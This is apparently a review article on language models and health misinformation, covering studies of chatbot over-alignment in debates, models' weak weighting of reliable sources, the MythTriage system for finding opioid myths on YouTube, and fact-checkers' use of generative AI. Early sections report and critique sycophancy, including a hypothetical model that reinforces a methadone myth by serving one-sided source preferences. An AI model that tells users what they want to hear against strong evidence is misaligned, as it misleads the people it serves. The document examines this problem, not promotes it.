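Jiang and colleagues describe the shift as over-alignment, meaning that the model adapts too readily to the user. But the researchers had assigned GPT-4o a strong starting position, so it had little room to move except toward the participant, and it may only have been returning to its usual even-handedness. A debate with someone who barely argued would help separate the two explanations. The topics were also mostly questions of value, on which conceding a good point is reasonable. The experiment did not test the worrying case for misinformation, in which a chatbot corrects a false belief at first and partly agrees with it later in the conversation.

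The study belongs to research on bidirectional human-AI alignment, the idea that people and AI systems adapt to each other. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) set out the concept in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* after reviewing more than 400 papers, and Mitra has since helped organize workshops on it. The human side includes learning to understand and criticize what a system produces, which is harder for participants who cannot tell how much a chatbot has adapted to them.

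### Can a model recognize a reliable source?

Better controls would help only if models could carry out the request. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, running nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news outlet had given a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and in how reliable experts rated them.

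A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one. When the researchers compared pairs of outlets, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the change correlated with reliability at 0.03 and with popularity at 0.07. Newer and larger models were better at keeping a correct answer, which GPT-5 did in 92% of cases, but no better at telling sources apart.

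The models could tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones to some extent. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each source before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores. But the link between actual reliability and the change in answer rose only to 0.09. A user who asks for reputable sources might therefore get a sensible list of outlets beneath an answer that gives them no special weight. However, reliable and unreliable outlets were equally likely to supply a wrong figure in the experiment, so ignoring both made sense for a model that could already answer correctly.

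A source can also seem careful when it isn't. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error spanning 0.06 percentage points for a sample of 2,400, when the span should be more than three points.

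Adding valid statistics to the description of a source's method moved the models' estimates further toward that source. Adding impossible statistics had about 74% as much effect. Each model identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time when reviewing the claim alone. But in the group discussion, Opus 4.5 questioned it in only 15% of its written reasoning, and still endorsed the source in about two-thirds of those cases.

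Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for, and concluded that it produced general suspicion instead of selective judgment. Their figures are more encouraging for some models. The checklist cut GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate and 0 means following the others. But an ordinary user would not know which errors to list.

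Repeating a claim can also change which source a model favors, which bears directly on Mitra's concern about volume. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models generally preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals. Showing the models the same social media claim twice reversed the preference for government, even when both copies came from one user. The models were fairly small or old, and the sources were fictional. Still, someone who publishes a falsehood on many pages may be able to make a model favor it over a correct statement that a health agency published once.

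Newer models show some caution about hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) presented the same information either as something learned or after the words "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the information's effect by 2 to 9 percentage points in 13 of 15 setups, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, Jhang did not test how models choose between two named publications, which is harder than discounting an anonymous remark.

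### When the preference protects a false belief

Following people's preferences about sources can reinforce misinformation even if the model judges sources perfectly, because some people want only sources that agree with them. A person convinced that methadone is just another addiction might ask for testimony from former patients and no "establishment" medicine, and a model that did exactly that would strengthen the myth.

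Clark and colleagues anticipate this, writing that a system should not follow preferences "at the expense of all else" because doing so could produce sycophancy or weaken safeguards against harmful content. Avoiding sycophancy is one of their ten challenges, and they present the problem as a case of bidirectional alignment, in which AI systems must adapt to users and users must adapt to what the systems can do.

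This answer gives the right limit but no way to apply it. The formula measures only how closely the model's answer matches what the user wants, so the one-sided answer about methadone would count as well aligned. Designers could let users choose the form of an answer, such as its length, citations and plain language, but refuse preferences that would hide strong contrary evidence. Many requests fall between these two kinds. A patient who asks to hear from people with lived experience may be avoiding medical evidence, or may already have heard it from a doctor. A model could meet that request and still state briefly what the evidence shows.

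## Language models in detecting and checking false claims

Language models can also help people find and check false claims. Mitra's group has built a system that detects health myths in large collections of videos and has interviewed professional fact-checkers about using generative AI in their daily work.

### Detecting myths in YouTube videos

In *MythTriage*, Hayoung Jung, Mitra and colleagues measured how often YouTube videos promote eight myths about opioid use disorder. Five are the same myths used in the comparison of GPT-4 with Reddit. The other three are that detoxification is an effective treatment, that patients should take medication only briefly, and that kratom, a plant-based drug, is a safe, non-addictive alternative to opioids.

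The researchers ran 73 searches and collected the top ten results under each of YouTube's four sort orders, which gave them 1,776 different videos. They then followed YouTube's top four recommendations from each video, and repeated this until they were five levels deep. The recommendations led to 164,085 different videos, far too many for experts to label. The team therefore built a system, also called MythTriage, that works as follows:

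1. Six clinical researchers labeled 310 of the search videos. For each myth, they decided whether the video supported it, opposed it or did neither. One speaker who refused to count time on Suboxone as "clean time", for example, supported the myth that medication merely replaces one drug with another.
2. The team tested ten LLMs against these labels, using each video's title, description, tags and transcript. GPT-4o did best.
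3. GPT-4o labeled the other 1,466 search videos. The team used those labels to train DeBERTa, a much smaller and cheaper model, separately for each myth.
4. DeBERTa labels each new video. Its label stands unless its confidence falls below a set threshold, or the label is of a kind that DeBERTa often got wrong in testing.
5. In those harder cases, GPT-4o labels the video instead, and its label is final.

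The researchers measured performance with the macro F1 score. For each of the three labels, precision (P) is the share of videos given that label that were labeled correctly, and recall (R) is the share of videos truly in that category that were given the label. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average over the three labels. A system that always answered "neither" would be right about most videos but would score badly because it would never find a myth.

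MythTriage scored between 0.68 and 0.86, depending on the myth, with a median of 0.81. GPT-4o alone scored 0.82 to 0.87, and DeBERTa alone scored 0.60 to 0.78. MythTriage did worst on the myth that physical dependence is the same as addiction. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so a perfect score was unrealistic.

The table shows the team's estimates for labeling all the recommended videos for all eight myths.

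| Method | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8,209 | $59,500 |
| GPT-4o alone | 1,240 | $21,800 |
| MythTriage | 300 | $1,282 |

MythTriage cost 98% less than experts and 94% less than GPT-4o alone. The researchers priced the experts' time at the US federal minimum wage, so the real saving over clinical staff would be larger. The saving over GPT-4o depends heavily on which videos are labeled. Most of the recommended videos had nothing to do with opioids, and DeBERTa passed only 5.4% of the labels to GPT-4o. On the expert-labeled videos, which the team had chosen to be relevant, it passed on an average of 43%.

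Suppose a health department has 1,000 videos about opioid treatment, a clinician costs $50 an hour, and DeBERTa passes 40% of the labels to GPT-4o. The hourly rate and the 40% share are invented for illustration, while the other numbers follow from the paper. At three minutes per video, the clinician would need 50 hours to label everything, which would cost $2,500. GPT-4o alone would cost about $133. MythTriage would cost about $53, plus a little for running DeBERTa, so it would save roughly 60% rather than 94%. If the system flagged 200 videos as supporting a myth, having the clinician check them all would add ten hours and $500. For a collection this small, the number of videos a person has to check affects the total cost much more than the choice between GPT-4o and MythTriage.

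On YouTube, about 20% of the search results supported the myths and 30% opposed them. Results for kratom were the worst, with 36% supporting myths and 22% opposing them. For Suboxone, 25% supported myths and 56% opposed them. Sorting by date, views or rating instead of relevance, YouTube's default, shifted the results toward the myths.

The share of recommended videos that supported myths fell from 4.9% at the first level to 0.3% at the fifth, as the recommendations moved to unrelated subjects. Even a low rate of labeling errors could account for much of that 0.3%. But for a viewer who kept choosing videos that supported myths, the share rose from 12.7% of recommendations at the first level to 22.2% by the fifth. The team collected results without a user's viewing history and counted videos rather than views, so the study cannot show what people with OUD watched.

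### How fact-checkers began using generative AI

MythTriage looks for myths that specialists have already refuted, but fact-checkers often face claims nobody has examined. One fact-checker told Wolfe and Mitra that academic tests are "always retrospective", because researchers can search for evidence that did not exist when a claim first appeared. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), the British charity Full Fact and similar organizations use software to find checkable claims, then select those they consider worth checking. Their published verdicts therefore cannot show how common a falsehood is, but MythTriage can estimate this.

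Juneja and Mitra's 2022 study described fact-checking as work that people and software do together. It distinguished the roles of editors, investigators, social media managers, and advocates who pursue long-term goals such as media literacy. The fact-checkers wanted tools to reduce their exposure to harmful content, but distrusted promises to automate work that needs human expertise.

After the release of ChatGPT, Wolfe and Mitra held 30 interviews with 38 people at 29 fact-checking organizations in 19 countries, between October 2023 and January 2024. They interviewed technology staff as well as people in the roles covered by the earlier study, and grouped the uses of generative AI into five areas.

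| Area | Already in use | Only imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Making dense reports easier to read | Drafting fact-checks for a person to review |
| Investigation | Transcribing and translating material | Finding where a piece of content first appeared |
| Audience management | Writing titles and summaries for social media | Predicting whether an article or a video would suit readers better |
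| Technology | Summarizing groups of similar claims | Detecting coordinated influence campaigns |
| Advocacy | None reported | Teaching media literacy through chatbot games |

Most of the working uses supported an investigation without deciding its outcome. One participant received an email every six hours with ChatGPT's summary of 200 headlines from websites known for misinformation. If the summary missed a story, the fact-checker might lose a lead but would not publish a false verdict as a result.

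The technological obstacles included unpredictable responses to prompts and the work of checking every output. One participant said it was "just as quick for us to go and find" information without ChatGPT. Organizations also worried about money, confidential material and their reputations. Two participants considered 90% accuracy too low because a fact-checker that publishes a serious mistake may not regain its readers' trust. Wolfe and Mitra call the obstacles outside the organizations environmental. Rules on AI were unclear, technology companies paid skilled staff more than fact-checkers could, and the models performed poorly in many African languages.

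### Who writes and who verifies

The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for fact-checkers, requires its members to treat all sides alike, show their sources, disclose their funding, explain their methods and correct errors openly. Wolfe and Mitra found that generative AI conflicts with all five principles. A model's answer can change with the wording of a question or reflect a bias in its training data. The model may invent sources and cannot reliably explain how it reached its answer. If it gives someone a false answer in a private chat, a fact-checker may never see or correct the error.

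The conflict over funding is less direct. The IFCN wants to know who funds a fact-checker, whereas Wolfe and Mitra object that AI developers disclose little about their training data and refuse to pay the publishers who supplied it. Better software could solve some of the other problems. For example, a tool that links each statement to its source article lets readers check the source, even though the model's reasoning remains obscure.

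Wolfe and Mitra propose a matrix, with examples from their interviews, that classifies content by who produces it and who verifies it. The matrix is meant to help designers decide where a person must be involved.

| | A person produces it | A model produces it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person verifies it** | An editor reviews a colleague's article | A fact-checker reviews a generated summary |
| **A model verifies it** | Software looks for errors in a finished draft | One model refines the prompts for another |

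Every participant insisted that a person review AI-generated material before publication. They generally accepted using models to check models' output only when the stakes were low or there was a clear test of success. They disagreed most about having people check what a model writes. Checking a social media summary takes a moment, but checking a full article could take as long as writing it and could reduce an experienced investigator to correcting a machine's mistakes.

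MythTriage is hard to place in the matrix. Models produced its 1.3 million labels, and experts checked only a sample to estimate the error rate. That is reasonable for measuring how common a myth is, because researchers can account for a known error rate. It would not be good enough for a published verdict on a politician's statement, where one mistake can mislead readers and harm the politician.

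### A message's path through a tipline

A tipline is a messaging service to which the public sends suspicious claims for fact-checking. Fact-checkers use it to learn what is circulating on private services such as WhatsApp, where they cannot simply search for falsehoods. For *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work*, Wolfe and Mitra interviewed 24 people at 20 organizations about where generative models fit into tiplines and other data systems. Like the first study, it appeared in 2024. Of the 19 organizations it lists, 18 had also taken part in the first study, and some quotations appear in both. The two papers are therefore better read as one body of evidence than as independent confirmation.

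Suppose a voter forwards a WhatsApp message claiming that polling stations in her city will close at noon. No single organization reported every step below, but together their practices would handle her message like this:

1. **Intake.** A model removes the greetings and emojis and restates the claim in a sentence. One organization also wanted its chatbot to ask the sender for details that investigators could use.
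2. **Analysis.** A model rates the message's urgency from 0 to 100 and groups it with similar claims.
3. **Retrieval.** Software converts the claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the organization's past fact-checks. It ranks them by cosine similarity, (a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning.
4. **Reply.** GPT-4 writes an answer based on the closest articles. If none of them covers the claim, it should admit that it doesn't know, and a person can investigate.
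5. **Sharing.** The organization adds the claim to a database it shares with other fact-checkers, who can see whether the same rumor is spreading elsewhere.

Mistakes can enter at several points. The archive might contain an article about polling hours in another city, and software that compares meanings could rank it first because the wording is almost identical. GPT-4 might then cite that genuine fact-check while telling the voter the wrong closing time.

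One organization was testing a GPT-4 tipline along these lines for a service with more than 70,000 users. Users most often complained that the chatbot could not answer. In most of those cases the archive had no answer, so the chatbot's response was correct. Such a tipline helps least with new rumors, because someone must investigate them first.

### Open or proprietary models

An organization that builds a tipline has to choose between an open model, which it can download and run on its own computers, and a proprietary model, which it can use only through the owner's service. Wolfe and Mitra call a model open only if its developer also discloses what the training data contained. Models that are free to download but lack this disclosure are usually called open-weight.

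Most participants preferred open models. After OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in November 2023, one participant worried about building products on a company that might go bankrupt. Others did not want to send confidential investigations to an outside company, or objected to developers profiting from journalists' work without permission. Open models also gave fact-checkers more control over tone and over how the models handled hateful material, which fact-checkers must be able to analyze.

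Most nevertheless used proprietary models, mainly OpenAI's. GPT-4 performed better on general tasks, especially in languages other than English, and needed no specialist to set it up. One participant paid only a couple of dollars a month for an OpenAI model and expected an open one to save little money and perform worse. The safeguards that hindered analysis of hateful posts were useful when the public used the system. Some organizations also hoped to reach ChatGPT's large audience or earn money from OpenAI.

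The difference in performance may have narrowed since then. In 2024, Wolfe and Mitra judged the best open chat models comparable to proprietary ones from six months earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months.

Such estimates depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months across 17 benchmarks when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Private questions are probably the better guide for fact-checkers, who need a model to handle claims it has not seen. Either way, a model a few months behind today's best is far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, so performance is a weaker reason to avoid open models than it was. The cost of hardware and technical staff remains a problem, and an organization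 would still have to test the model in its own languages.

### What had changed by 2025

*Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) offers a more recent comparison, based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers from 28 organizations that operate in 41 countries. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, according to a companion paper by the same researchers, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026).

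By then, participants were using AI for transcription, summaries, gathering evidence and finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim. Some organizations had built their own systems or offered the public a chatbot, which had mostly been at the testing stage in Wolfe and Mitra's interviews. The fact-checkers still wanted people to lead the work, and still complained of hallucinations, untraceable sources, high costs and uneven performance across languages.

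Both teams relied on interviews, which record what people do and think but cannot show whether AI made fact-checks faster or more accurate. A participant may believe that a tool saves an hour without counting the time spent checking its output. Measuring the effect would require timing similar investigations with and without the tool and having independent reviewers look for errors. The teams also interviewed different samples, so their findings cannot show how quickly adoption grew.

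Pressure to adopt AI has grown for reasons unrelated to its quality. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* links the turn toward AI partly to large cuts in fact-checkers' funding since early 2025. Meta has also replaced its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. On X, which developed the system, a note appears only if contributors who have usually rated notes differently agree it is helpful. Since 2025, X has let language models draft notes for people to rate.

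These AI-written notes fit the part of Wolfe and Mitra's matrix where a model writes and people verify, except that the people are volunteers instead of trained fact-checkers. The professionals whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed thought this could work for simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, but they wanted to keep complex or potentially harmful claims for themselves. They have an obvious interest in dividing the work this way, but they also had practical reasons, including that notes on divisive subjects appear slowly and that the models understand local politics poorly.

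Participants also reported that audiences increasingly ask chatbots directly to check claims, so it matters whether chatbots can find professional fact-checks. One person Wolfe and Mitra interviewed had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect webpages, until the company offered payment. The same participant feared that people would end up on "information islands", using chatbots that had no access to the fact-checkers' work.

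ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that blocking a crawler used for AI search can keep a fact-check out of a chatbot's answers. If a company uses separate crawlers for search and training, a publisher can allow the search crawler and block the training one. Otherwise, the publisher must either let a company that won't pay use its work or let the chatbot answer without it. Even when a chatbot can access fact-checks, models often give a reliable source little more weight than an unreliable one. ASL19 also calls for shared standards that would help AI systems find and interpret fact-checks without losing their context. For instance, a chatbot that retrieves only the headline of a fact-check could repeat the false claim and leave out the verdict.
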